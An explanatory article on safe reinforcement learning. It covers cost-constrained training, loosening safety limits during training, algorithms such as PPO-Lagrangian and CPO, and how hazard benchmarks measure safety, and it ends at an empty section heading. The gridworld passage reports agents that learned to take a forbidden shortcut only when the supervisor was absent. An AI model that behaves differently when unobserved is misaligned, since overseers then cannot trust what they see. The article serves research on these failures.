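# Relaxing safety constraints during training in reinforcement learning with hazardous states

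## Hazards, costs and the difference between training and deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some of the errors do harm, such as a robot arm striking a person. Its methods usually set a limit on harm and look for the most rewarding behaviour within it. Many of them loosen or suspend that limit during training and enforce it fully only after deployment, when the program goes into use. This is based on the plausible idea that a program will find better solutions if it can make mistakes somewhere harmless, but there is a risk that those mistakes become habits.

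### Agents, rewards and costs

Researchers call the learning program an agent. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that the designer has chosen to track progress on the task. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it assigns a probability to each action in each state. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's parameters. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions along the way. The agent's objective is the expected return,

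J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E denotes the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value.

A hazardous state is one that the designer marks as harmful, such as a tile of lava, a collision or a robot outside its permitted area. It counts as hazardous even if the agent can easily recover from it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists several competing definitions of safety. In one of the simplest, which is close to the definition used here, people label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe one. In another, an agent is safe if it can always get back to where it has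 been. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) rejects that criterion as a general rule because it forbids irreversible good actions as well as irreversible bad ones.

The obvious way to discourage hazards is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Ray and colleagues argue that a designer cannot derive the right penalty from a safety requirement in advance, and so may choose one too small to prevent unsafe behaviour or so large that the agent learns nothing. They add that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not ensure safety during training. The range of workable penalties can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty coefficient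 of 1, the robot incurred massive costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it avoided them but never learned to earn any reward.

The standard alternative keeps harm in its own ledger. Alongside the reward, the environment issues a cost, often simply 1 for each step in a hazardous state and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a decision problem with both signals and a cost limit d:

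maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected cumulative cost, computed the same way as the return. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. The designer no longer has to say how much reward a collision is worth, only how much cost is tolerable. Ray and colleagues, for instance, set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a feasible policy could spend 2.5 percent of its time in contact with hazards. They also dropped the discount. That choice has consequences, since under discounting a collision late in an episode uses up less of the limit than the same collision at the start.

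### Average limits and per-episode limits

Suppose a policy incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 50 in the tenth, for an average of 5 per episode. This policy exactly meets an expected constraint of 5, which limits only the average cost. Under a trajectory constraint of 5, which every episode must meet, it violates the constraint in a tenth of its episodes, with a cost ten times the limit.

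A trajectory constraint is expressed mathematically as a probability-one constraint: the probability that an episode's total cost stays within d must equal 1. Passing a finite number of test episodes doesn't prove that a policy satisfies this constraint. For example, a policy that exceeds its limit in 1 percent of episodes has about a 90 percent chance of completing ten test episodes without a violation. Probability constraints, also called chance constraints, fall between limits on average cost and probability-one constraints. They require episodes to stay within the limit with at least a stated probability. The example policy satisfies a chance constraint set at 95 percent, because it stays within the limit in 99 percent of episodes, but it fails the probability-one constraint.

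A constraint on expected cost does limit how often single episodes can be very harmful. Because costs cannot be negative, a policy with an average cost of 5 can reach 50 in at most one episode in ten, so the example has as many episodes at that level of harm as the average allows. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses a related inequality: the chance of entering an unsafe state at all is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer can therefore guarantee at most a 10 percent chance of any contact by limiting the average to 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, though this rules out some acceptable policies. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that, with a suitable cost function, an expected constraint can imply a probability constraint without being equivalent to it. *Probabilistic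 Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cumulative constraint as a more lenient form of the probabilistic one, which is true for limits of the usual size, but a limit as low as 0.1 makes the cumulative constraint stricter.

Per-episode limits also change what the agent has to know. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two actions. Going left earns reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. With a damage budget of Δ, the best plan is to go left Δ times and then right. An agent that sees only its position cannot follow this plan, because its position is the same before every action. Its only safe policy is to go right immediately, which earns the least. Castellano and colleagues solve this by adding the remaining budget to what the agent observes. Under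 an expected constraint, the agent does not need to keep track of past damage.

None of these limits on totals prevents a particular bad action. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy can meet its expected budget and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour, which is unacceptable where a single manoeuvre can cause a failure. Constraints on each step prevent such bursts. According to Wachi and colleagues, the stricter formulations, which require constraints to hold with probability one, generally achieve more safety but less reward.

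The best-known algorithms limit the average cost per episode, so the agent can use a looser limit in different ways. Raising the limit from 5 to 25 could allow a cost of 25 in every episode, or a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine. The limit does not determine which of these happens during training.

### How PPO-Lagrangian and CPO work

PPO-Lagrangian attaches an adjustable price on cost to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy through a series of modest updates. It seeks the policy that maximizes

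J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the weight λ, never below zero, is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of episodes the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit and resets the weight:

new λ = max(0, old λ + α(J_C(π) − d)),

with α a small learning rate. Take d = 25 and α = 0.02. While episodes cost 75 on average, λ rises by 1 at every update and the agent finds hazards more and more expensive. Once the average has dropped to 15, λ falls by 0.2 per update. If costs stay below the limit for long enough, λ reaches zero, and the agent is then training as though the constraint did not exist.

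This rule spares the designer from guessing a penalty, but it adjusts the weight too late. The weight keeps rising while cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the policy comes into compliance. The high weight then pushes cost well below the limit, often reducing reward. The weight falls until cost climbs back over the limit, so it is lowest just as the violation begins. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern from control engineering, where a controller that responds only to accumulated error tends to overshoot and oscillate. In one of their runs, cost and weight oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of step. They damped the oscillations by making the weight also depend on the current violation and how fast it is changing.

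Theorems for Lagrangian methods guarantee compliance only for the policy at convergence, as Achiam and colleagues note. The proofs require the penalty weight to change more slowly than the policy, so training may pass through many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect, as Stooke and colleagues observe. Even the guarantee at convergence depends on assumptions that a neural network trained for a fixed number of steps may not meet, and the survey table by Wachi and colleagues lists PPO-Lagrangian as having no safety guarantee during or after training. Averaging can also hide violations. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) uses a measure that does not let safer periods of training offset violations in others. By that measure, the paper reports, existing Lagrangian-type methods with good reward guarantees either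 accumulate ever more violation or converge only on average, with the individual policies still oscillating.

Staying near a cost limit early in training is weak evidence that a policy will stay there later. Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty weight on cost during training. The robot stayed close to its limit for about 350 updates because it could not yet run. Once it learned to run, its cost rose faster than the weight could increase. Starting with a very high weight of 1,000 kept simpler robots within their limits but could cut their reward substantially.

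Achiam and colleagues' answer was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). At each update, CPO uses recent episodes to estimate how a small policy change would affect reward and cost, carrying no weight over from the previous update. It then finds the change that most improves reward while keeping the estimated cost within d and the new policy close to the old one. The closeness requirement defines a trust region, a neighbourhood in which the estimates should be accurate. If a bad step has left the policy so far over the limit that no small change would restore compliance, CPO temporarily ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost fastest.

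CPO comes with a bound on how badly a single update can go wrong:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost relative to the old policy. The bound is proven but loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so for these values the bound does not rule out any policy. Achiam and colleagues derived a version of the update with a strict guarantee but judged its steps too small to be practical. The algorithm that people run replaces the exact problem with approximations computed from sampled episodes.

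In the original experiments, CPO kept closer to its limits than the Lagrangian method did, but Ray and colleagues found the reverse on 18 harder simulated robot tasks. They scaled each result so that ordinary PPO, trained without regard to cost, scored 1. At the end of training, violations of the limit averaged 0.593 for CPO and 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO also earned more reward, at 0.784 compared with 0.24. The two sets of experiments are not entirely comparable, because Ray and colleagues left out a learned predictor of failures that the original CPO experiments had mostly used to tighten the constraint. They attributed CPO's violations to approximation error.

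Training can also be unsafe because algorithms like these learn from fresh experience and keep no store of old episodes. Ray and colleagues note that such agents must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Some harm during training is therefore part of how these methods work, even when the designer relaxes no safety constraints, and adjusting the weight or the step size does not remove it.

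### Two phases with two limits

Whether harm in training matters depends on where training takes place. Stooke and colleagues state the strict version of the problem, which is to maximize the final policy's reward while keeping every policy during training within the limit d. That standard is right for a robot learning among people but needlessly strict for a program learning in a simulator, where a crash wastes only a little computing time.

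*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a short conference abstract by Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023), formalized the lenient version, and their 2024 full paper of the same title developed it. The problem consists of two CMDPs and a training budget of B episodes. The CMDPs are identical except for their cost limits, which are d_t during training and d_d at deployment, with d_t at least as large as d_d. In a simulator, d_t can be infinite, which removes the constraint from training. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those that meet d_d. The agent's behavior during training does not affect the score, provided it respects d_t.

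Under this definition, every policy that meets the strict limit also meets the loose one, so the loose limit adds no new candidates for the final policy. An ideal learner that could compare all policies at once would gain nothing from relaxation. Any benefit must come from the search, with the loose limit helping an imperfect algorithm reach good feasible policies that it would otherwise miss. Training under d_t throughout is not enough, however, because the best policy for the loose limit will usually break the strict one. Shperberg and colleagues therefore use a cost-limit curriculum, a schedule that moves the limit from d_t to d_d as training proceeds.

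Ordinary constrained algorithms also break their limits during training, as the oscillations of PPO-Lagrangian show. Shperberg and colleagues distinguish their setting from these older methods, which are designed to reach compliance quickly and in which violations along the way count as a defect. In their setting, the designer permits violations during training in the hope of a better final policy.

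Their example is a team of rescue workers who pull people out of freezing water. On a real call, a worker has three minutes before hypothermia sets in. In training, the team practises in warmer water, where fifteen minutes is tolerable. The time allowed then shrinks until the workers can finish within three minutes.

In the formal problem, only the limit changes between training and deployment, from 15 to 3. In the story, the water also changes, from warm to freezing. The longer limit is harmless because the training pool is warm, so a trainee who stays in for ten minutes incurs ten units of cost but comes to no harm. If the team had trained in freezing water with a limit of fifteen minutes, the formal problem would be the same, but the trainees would be dead. Cold water also numbs the hands, so an action that works in the warm pool may fail on a real call. The physics of the environment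 would then differ between the two CMDPs, although they are supposed to share it.

### What counts as relaxation

The rescue workers show how easily different changes pass under one name. Four are worth keeping apart.

| Relaxation | What the designer changes for training | Example with a lava tile |
|---|---|---|
| Looser limit | The total cost allowed | Ten steps on lava per episode, where deployment allows one |
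| Softer penalty | The price of each unit of cost, with the stated limit left alone | Each step on lava subtracts 1 from the reward, where a full penalty would subtract 10 |
| Softened hazard | The environment itself | The lava is warm and does no damage |
| Permission | The rule about what counts as a violation | Lava is ordinary floor until deployment |

A looser limit still leaves the agent with a record of its costs and, past a certain point, a reason to reduce them. Permitting a hazardous act removes both, so the agent learns that the act is acceptable and must then treat it as forbidden at deployment. In practice, a looser limit can amount to permission. If a PPO-Lagrangian agent trains under a limit d_t so generous that its costs never reach it, λ falls to zero and stays there. The limit then has no effect, and nothing in the training objective distinguishes lava from floor. A softer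 penalty can also arise unintentionally. An algorithm that starts with λ = 0 and raises it slowly gives the agent a period of nearly free exploration, even when the limit is at its deployment value from the first episode.

The four approaches also differ in how they affect harm during training. On a physical machine, a looser limit, a softer penalty or outright permission tends to cause more real damage, while softening the hazard reduces or prevents it. In a simulator, none of the four causes real damage, so the only open question is what the agent learns.

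Extra protection during training exposes the agent to less hazard than it may meet at deployment, whereas relaxation exposes it to more. One form of protection is a shield, a mechanism outside the policy that checks each action before it takes effect and substitutes a safer one where necessary. Shperberg and colleagues describe a related method by Turchetta and co-authors, in which a teacher temporarily alters the environment to steer an endangered agent back to safe states. An agent that behaved safely in training may become unsafe once the protection is removed, because the shield may have been blocking its unsafe actions. Tomashevskiy ran the same learned driving policies with and without a shield, and the average collision rate was 0.0069 with it and 0.0822 without. Those policies had not trained behind the shield, so the figures do not measure the effect of removing a shield from an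 agent that has come to depend on it, but they do show that a good safety record under protection may be weak evidence that the policy itself is safe.

### Too strict to learn, too loose to unlearn

Suppose an agent must cross a hazardous strip to reach the reward. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so when it strays into the strip, it incurs cost and nearly always wanders out before reaching the other side. Its experience therefore contains a lot of cost and almost no reward. Under a strict cost limit, the best policy it can find is to stand still, which is safe but earns no reward. Gu and colleagues likewise note that a limit of zero or below can ruin reward, while loose limits may fail to keep the agent safe as it learns.

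If there is also a long detour that avoids the strip, an agent training under a loose limit is likely to discover the short crossing first and become good at it. When the limit tightens, the agent needs to take the detour instead, and an algorithm that changes its policy in small steps can remain stuck with a crossing that breaks the deployment limit. Shperberg and colleagues produced both failures in a toy environment called RiverGrid. On one map, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian never left the starting point under the strict limit. On another, the same algorithms complied when trained under the strict limit from the start, but broke the deployment limit after training under fixed schedules that began loose.

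The two maps suggest that whether relaxing safety constraints during training helps depends largely on how closely the safe solution resembles the risky one. A rescuer who has practised fifteen-minute swims may learn to finish in three minutes by swimming faster. But if the only three-minute rescue is to throw a rope from the bank, practising the swim does not prepare the rescuer for it.

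## How benchmarks with hazardous states measure safety

To find out whether a loose safety limit in training helped or hurt, most researchers measure harm in a few shared test environments called benchmarks. A benchmark's designers decide which states are hazardous, what the agent can observe and how much cost each unsafe step adds. A result's meaning depends on these decisions. An agent with a cost of 20 may have brushed against vases for twenty steps or lost 20 points of health in one fall. It may have been tested on the training map or on one it had never seen.

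### Gridworlds

A gridworld is a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of gridworlds covering eight safety problems. Each board is at most 10 by 10 cells, the agent observes the whole board, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent typically gains 50 points of reward for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point per step.

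In the island navigation task, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water, which breaks it and ends the episode. The agent also receives its distance from the nearest water. The designers require that distance to stay above zero even while the agent is learning, so the training limit is as strict as the deployment limit. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could treat the distance as a constraint, so the result is only a baseline for unconstrained learning. MASA's *Safety Gridworlds*, part of a more recent software toolkit, adds an explicit cost function to the task so that researchers can train agents under a cost limit.

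The lava world tests the agent on a map that it did not train on. In training, a bridge crosses a lake of lava at a fixed place, and the test moves that bridge up or down by one cell. The designers provide only one training map because an agent that had practised on many lava maps would find the test familiar. Standing still for a whole episode scores −100, while walking directly to the goal scores well above zero. On the shifted map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. No one had relaxed a safety rule in this experiment, so moving a hazard by one cell can be enough to make a trained agent unsafe.

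Each of these environments also has a performance function, a second score that the agent never observes and that measures what the designers wanted. It is identical to the reward in island navigation and the lava world, but differs in other tasks, such as the absent supervisor. In that task, the agent can take a shortcut across a yellow tile. The reward includes a 30-point penalty for crossing the tile only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. The performance function deducts the 30 points in every episode. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. This resembles relaxation by permission, since the penalty is lifted for part of training and the agent learns when.

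MiniGrid, a widely used library of small grid tasks, has several with lava. In the Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap*, the agent must pass through a narrow opening in a strip of lava, and in the Farama Foundation's *Crossing* it must find the one safe crossing point in each of several lava streams. The agent in Lava Gap observes only a 7-by-7 patch of cells. Touching lava ends the episode in failure, and the tasks have no separate cost signal. The scoring rule in the Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* shows what follows from that. A successful episode earns

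1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps),

and any failure earns 0, whether the agent fell into lava or ran out of time. Suppose the maximum is 100 steps. A safe detour of 40 steps earns 0.64. A short cut of 10 steps earns 0.91, so even if the agent falls into the lava one time in five, the short cut averages about 0.73 and is the better choice. Researchers who want to study cost limits in MiniGrid have to add the cost themselves.

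In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues introduced HazardWorld, a benchmark in which the agent receives its safety rule as an English sentence. One sentence allows it to walk on lava up to five times. Others require it to stay more than two steps away from water, or to avoid water once it has walked on grass. The agent moves on a 13-by-13 grid, observes a 7-by-7 patch of it, and earns reward by collecting a ball, a box and a key. Each step that breaks the rule adds 1 to the agent's cost. The limit on this cost is part of the sentence, so it varies from episode to episode. A second version uses a simulated robot instead of a grid.

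In the grid version of HazardWorld, Yang and colleagues train agents on 10,000 maps with 787 sentences, then evaluate them on 5,000 new maps with 197 new sentences. The rewards also change: the key is worth 3 points in training and −3 in evaluation. During this transfer test, the agent continues to learn from the new rewards, but the environment no longer penalizes it for breaking the rule. The test therefore measures whether an agent still follows a rule after enforcement has stopped, which is close to what a designer wants to know about deployment. The safety score is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, or zero if the average is below it, so an agent that uses its whole allowance scores the same as one that never touches a forbidden tile.

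All of these benchmarks estimate harm by counting it in sample episodes. MiniGridSafe, which Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, released in June 2026, makes it possible to calculate the risk instead. It adds slippery tiles, unreliable controls and other moving characters to MiniGrid, then automatically translates the environment into PRISM, a formal language for describing systems that involve chance. Software called a probabilistic model checker can then work out the risk of taking action a in state s:

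risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′).

The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next, and m(s′) is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Suppose an agent on a slippery tile has a 10 percent chance of sliding into lava, and otherwise reaches dry ground, where it can always avoid lava. The risk of that move is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in their lava experiment, so the move would count as unsafe under both.

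This number is a lower bound on the danger of a move, because a real policy may behave badly afterwards. Model checking can also calculate the probability that a particular policy reaches an unsafe state, even when failures are too rare to show up in a few test episodes. But current software handles every state individually, which restricts it to small environments. The calculation is also accurate only if the model matches the environment. MiniGridSafe guarantees this by generating the model from the environment itself, but for most other environments a person has to write the model.

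### Simulated robots and first-person scenes

Most work on continuous control, where actions are quantities such as motor forces, builds on Safety Gym, a suite that Ray and colleagues released in 2019. A robot moves across a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box into place. The robot is Point, which slides on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which walks on four legs. The things to avoid include fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons, moving objects called gremlins, and flat circles on the floor called hazards. Each combination of robot and task has one version without these and two with increasing numbers of them, which gives 18 environments with constraints.

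The robot senses its own motion and receives simulated lidar, a ring of readings that indicate how near objects are in each direction. Each lidar sensor responds to only one kind of object, so the agent never has to tell a vase from a goal. By default, the simulator computes these readings from the objects' known positions. This removes perception errors, which are an obvious potential cause of accidents with deployed robots.

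By default, the cost is 1 for every step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues combined all types of contact into one signal for their experiments, so touching a vase and a gremlin in the same step still gives a cost of 1, and a hard collision has the same cost as a light touch. Contact does not end the episode, which always lasts 1,000 steps, and the flat circles do not slow the robot down.

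Safety Gym sets no cost limit. The usual limit of 25 per episode comes from Ray and colleagues' experiments, and it allows 25 separate bumps or one slow drive across a hazard circle. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so an agent that stayed exactly at the limit would accumulate 250,000 unsafe steps without ever violating the constraint. For Doggo, which trained ten times as long, the figure is 2.5 million. OpenAI's announcement of the suite, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes the goal of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. An average limit of 25 is much more lenient than this goal, because an agent can meet it while colliding with something in every episode.

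In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite after developers stopped supporting a software component it relied on. They kept the three robots and added others, along with camera input and tasks for several agents at once. Some of the new hazards do not depend on the robot's location. In the velocity tasks, the robot earns more reward by moving faster, but its cost is calculated from its speed, so it has to limit its speed to stay safe and cannot just take a different route.

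Ji and colleagues discount future costs and Ray and colleagues do not, so the same limit can allow very different amounts of contact with hazards. With γ = 0.99, a robot could avoid hazards for the first 138 steps of a 1,000-step episode, touch them at every remaining step, and have a discounted cost just under 25. Without the discount, its cost would be 862. A reader comparing two studies with a limit of 25 needs to check which sum each uses.

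*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) replaces lidar with vision. It consists of six tasks built in the engine of the video game Doom, each with three difficulty levels. The agent receives a first-person colour image of 160 by 120 pixels with a 90-degree field of view, so it has to recognize hazards by their appearance and can be harmed by something behind it. In the harder levels of one task, the lights periodically go out and the harmful items become invisible. Tomilin and colleagues criticize Safety-Gymnasium's vision tasks for being essentially two-dimensional navigation, with hazards that stand still or follow fixed paths. In HASARD, some bystanders wander between randomly chosen points, and some tasks require the agent to judge height.

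HASARD's costs also reflect how serious the harm is. In Volcanic Venture, where the agent jumps between platforms to collect items, each step on lava costs 1 point of health. In Collateral Damage, the cost is the number of bystanders the agent kills with its rocket launcher. In Precipice Plunge, where the agent descends into a cave, a fall of up to 96 units does no damage, and each unit beyond that costs 0.1. A fall of 196 units therefore costs 10 and a fall of 296 units costs 20, whereas Safety Gym's default scoring would give both falls the same cost.

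Tomilin and colleagues set the default cost limits by experiment so that they are hard to meet but leave some margin for error. They also designed every task so that an agent can avoid cost entirely, so any harm within that margin is avoidable. On the easiest level of Volcanic Venture, ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, earned a reward of 51.6 at a cost of 173 per episode, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 42.4 at a cost of 52. For applications that cannot tolerate any error, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, the benchmark includes a hard-constraint mode with a limit of zero. In that mode, touching lava takes all the agent's health and ends the episode.

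### Three scores for the same training run

Researchers measure safety mainly by final cost, cumulative cost and cost rate. Final cost is the average cost per episode at the end of training. Cumulative cost is the total cost the agent incurs during training. Cost rate is cumulative cost divided by the number of training steps, and Ray and colleagues recommend it for measuring safety during training.

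These measures can give different results. For example, suppose two hypothetical agents train in an environment with 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25. Both have high costs at first and then settle at 20 per episode, but one trains for four times as long.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Costly period | 1,000 episodes at 70 | 2,000 episodes at 65 |
| Remaining training | 4,000 episodes at 20 | 18,000 episodes at 20 |
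| Final cost | 20 | 20 |
| Cumulative cost | 150,000 | 490,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.030 | 0.0245 |

The two agents have the same final cost, and both comply with the limit. The short run has a much lower cumulative cost. The long run has a lower cost rate, and it is the only one below 0.025, the rate that corresponds to meeting the limit on average throughout training. However, the long run had twice as many episodes over the limit, and its cost rate is lower only because the early harm is averaged over thousands of later episodes.

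Ray and colleagues acknowledge this dilution, and also that the cost rate cannot distinguish a steady cost from a widely varying one with the same average. They still prefer it to cumulative cost because it allows rough comparisons between runs of different lengths. Their formal rule for comparing agents uses the cost rate only when runs are equally long, in which case it always gives the same ranking as cumulative cost. They also reject counting only the cost above the limit, arguing that equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk whether they fall above or below it.

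Cumulative cost is the more relevant measure when an agent trains on a physical robot, and final cost is more relevant when it trains in a simulator. The choice strongly affects how relaxation is judged, because an agent that trains under a loose limit usually incurs more cost during training. Ranking agents by cost rate therefore strongly favors those trained without relaxation, while reporting only final cost ignores all harm during training.

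Even when a benchmark measures cost accurately, it also has to report reward, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid cost is to do nothing. On Safety Gym's six constrained Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian roughly met the cost limit but didn't learn to do the tasks. Its average violation was 0.021 and its average reward was 0.0, on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 1 for each.

The benchmarks also differ on how to rank an agent that stays safe but achieves little. Under Ray and colleagues' rules, an agent that meets the safety limit ranks above every agent that breaks it, however little it achieves. Leike and colleagues combine task success and safety in a single hidden score, and they point out that an inactive agent may score below one that reaches the goal unsafely. In one of their tasks, an agent that irreversibly pushes a box into a corner loses 10 points but still gets 50 for reaching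 the goal, while an agent that stands still loses 100 points in step penalties. Ray and colleagues' ranking suits harms that no gain in performance can justify, whereas a combined score suits harms that can be weighed against performance. A relaxed method that gains a lot of reward but slightly exceeds its limit would do well on the combined score and still rank below every compliant agent under Ray and colleagues' rules.

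### When deployment is only the end of training

In many studies, the "deployed" policy is the policy at the end of training, measured in its training environment. HASARD's main results, for instance, average the last ten data points of each training run. The benchmarks differ in how much changes before the final measurement, and in what happens to an agent that touches a hazard.

| Benchmark | After contact with a hazard | Conditions at the final measurement |
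|---|---|---|
| Island navigation | The episode ends | Same map |
| MiniGrid lava tasks | The episode ends with no reward | Same task, though Dist Shift has two versions |
| HazardWorld | The agent pays 1 and continues | New maps, wording and rewards |
| Safety Gym | The agent pays 1 per step and continues | New layouts of the same kind |
| HASARD, default mode | The agent pays according to the harm and usually continues | Same task, new random starting positions |

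Safety Gym is a less obvious case than the table suggests. It rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route. But the same random process generates the layouts throughout training. Ray and colleagues did not divide the layouts into training and test sets, although they note that their tools make this easy. They also suggested training an agent under one set of safety requirements and then moving it to another with the task unchanged, which is close to the problem of training under a loose limit and deploying under a strict one. OpenAI listed this sort of transfer among the open problems when it released the suite.

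Measuring at the end of training shows whether an algorithm can get back under the strict limit after a period under a loose one. But the algorithm is usually still receiving cost signals and correcting itself at that point. An agent that complies under continuous correction might not do so after the correction stops or the surroundings change. Because PPO-Lagrangian's cost can oscillate, a single final reading also depends partly on where in the cycle training happened to stop. Averaging the last several readings, as Tomilin and colleagues do, reduces that problem.

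Reversible hazards are a more serious limitation, because they favour relaxed constraints. A looser limit helps an agent by letting it pass through a hazard and discover what lies beyond. That is possible in Safety Gym, where a robot can drive across a forbidden circle and carry on to the goal. In a MiniGrid lava task, the first contact ends the episode, so allowing ten steps on lava would help the agent no more than allowing one. Evidence from environments with survivable hazards may therefore have little relevance to tasks in which the first error is fatal. Even a fatal hazard in a benchmark ends only one episode, since the simulator resets and the agent tries again.

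Results in HASARD can differ greatly between its default and hard constraints. When Tomilin and colleagues switched Volcanic Venture to hard constraints, PPO-Lagrangian's reward dropped from 42.4 to 1.15 because the penalty for exploring had become prohibitive. In Precipice Plunge, its reward rose from 147 under the default limit to 194 under the hard one, where it learned to climb down carefully. An agent can sometimes still learn when harm is irreversible, but results from the more lenient version of a task do not predict results from the stricter one.

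The limit on average cost has a different problem, because a final average below 25 can include a few disastrous episodes. Relaxed training could plausibly produce an agent that normally takes the safe route but occasionally reverts to the dangerous one it learned first. Reporting the worst episodes, or the share of episodes over the limit, would reveal this behavior.

The designers have good reasons for keeping their environments simple. Leike and colleagues argue that a small grid makes learning easy and leaves few other explanations for a failure. They describe their tasks as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a 10-by-10 board is unlikely to behave safely somewhere more complicated. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that excels in HASARD would be far from ready to drive a car. They defend the benchmark's simplicity partly on cost. A run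 of 500 million steps takes about two hours on one machine with a single graphics processor, so researchers without large budgets can repeat experiments and vary one thing at a time. Tomilin and colleagues also argue for studying vision and high-level decisions separately from realistic physics, because current methods cannot handle them all at once.

These arguments justify drawing conclusions from an agent's failure more than from its success. Leike and colleagues say that their own suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there isn't one. If an agent trained under a loose limit breaks the strict limit on a small grid, it has failed an easy test, so the designer has reason to distrust the training method. If it stays within the strict limit there, the designer still has to test it on hazards that have moved, with no further cost signals to correct it.

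## What can be proved about loosening the cost limit

A theorem holds for every task that meets its assumptions, not just the tasks someone has tested. Researchers have proved results about how much faster an agent can learn under a limit that starts loose, how much cost it can incur while learning, and what it must know in advance to avoid violations altogether. Most apply to small problems in which the agent can keep a separate estimate for every state. None guarantees that a neural network trained under a loose limit will comply once deployed.

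### Choosing the strictest limit the agent can manage

A schedule that tightens the limit by a fixed amount per episode does so whether or not the agent is ready. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) instead set the limit based on the agent's recent performance. Under their trajectory constraint, the agent receives an episode's reward only if the episode's total cost stays within the limit. An untrained agent under a strict limit may therefore receive no reward for thousands of episodes.

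For tasks where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, their rule amounts to this:

training limit = the smallest d, no lower than d_d, at which the current policy succeeds at a rate of at least β.

Here d_d is the deployment limit and β is a target rate, which is 0.5 in all the paper's experiments. Suppose d_d is 0, and seven of the agent's last ten episodes reached the goal, at costs of 2, 3, 5, 8, 8, 12 and 20. A limit of 8 counts five of the ten episodes as successes, while a limit of 7 counts only three, so the rule sets the limit to 8.

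Raising the limit never turns a success into a failure, so the right value can be found with a binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle of the range and discards the half that cannot contain the answer. The search reuses recorded training episodes (rollouts), so it needs no extra ones. Most experiments kept the latest ten rollouts for each task. If the agent gets worse, the limit loosens again.

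When fewer than half of the rollouts reach the goal, whatever their cost, the rule lowers β to the success rate the agent achieved. If none reach it, Tzannetos and colleagues say the rule falls back to the loosest limit, but their formula accepts any limit and so returns the strictest one. Anyone implementing the rule has to choose between the two.

Once the training limit has come down to the deployment limit d_d, about half of the recent episodes comply with it. This falls far short of every episode complying, so the agent must keep training under d_d. In practice the rule did well on grids with lava and on language models with a limited number of tokens, but the theorem behind it covers a much simpler problem.

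### The binary-tree theorem

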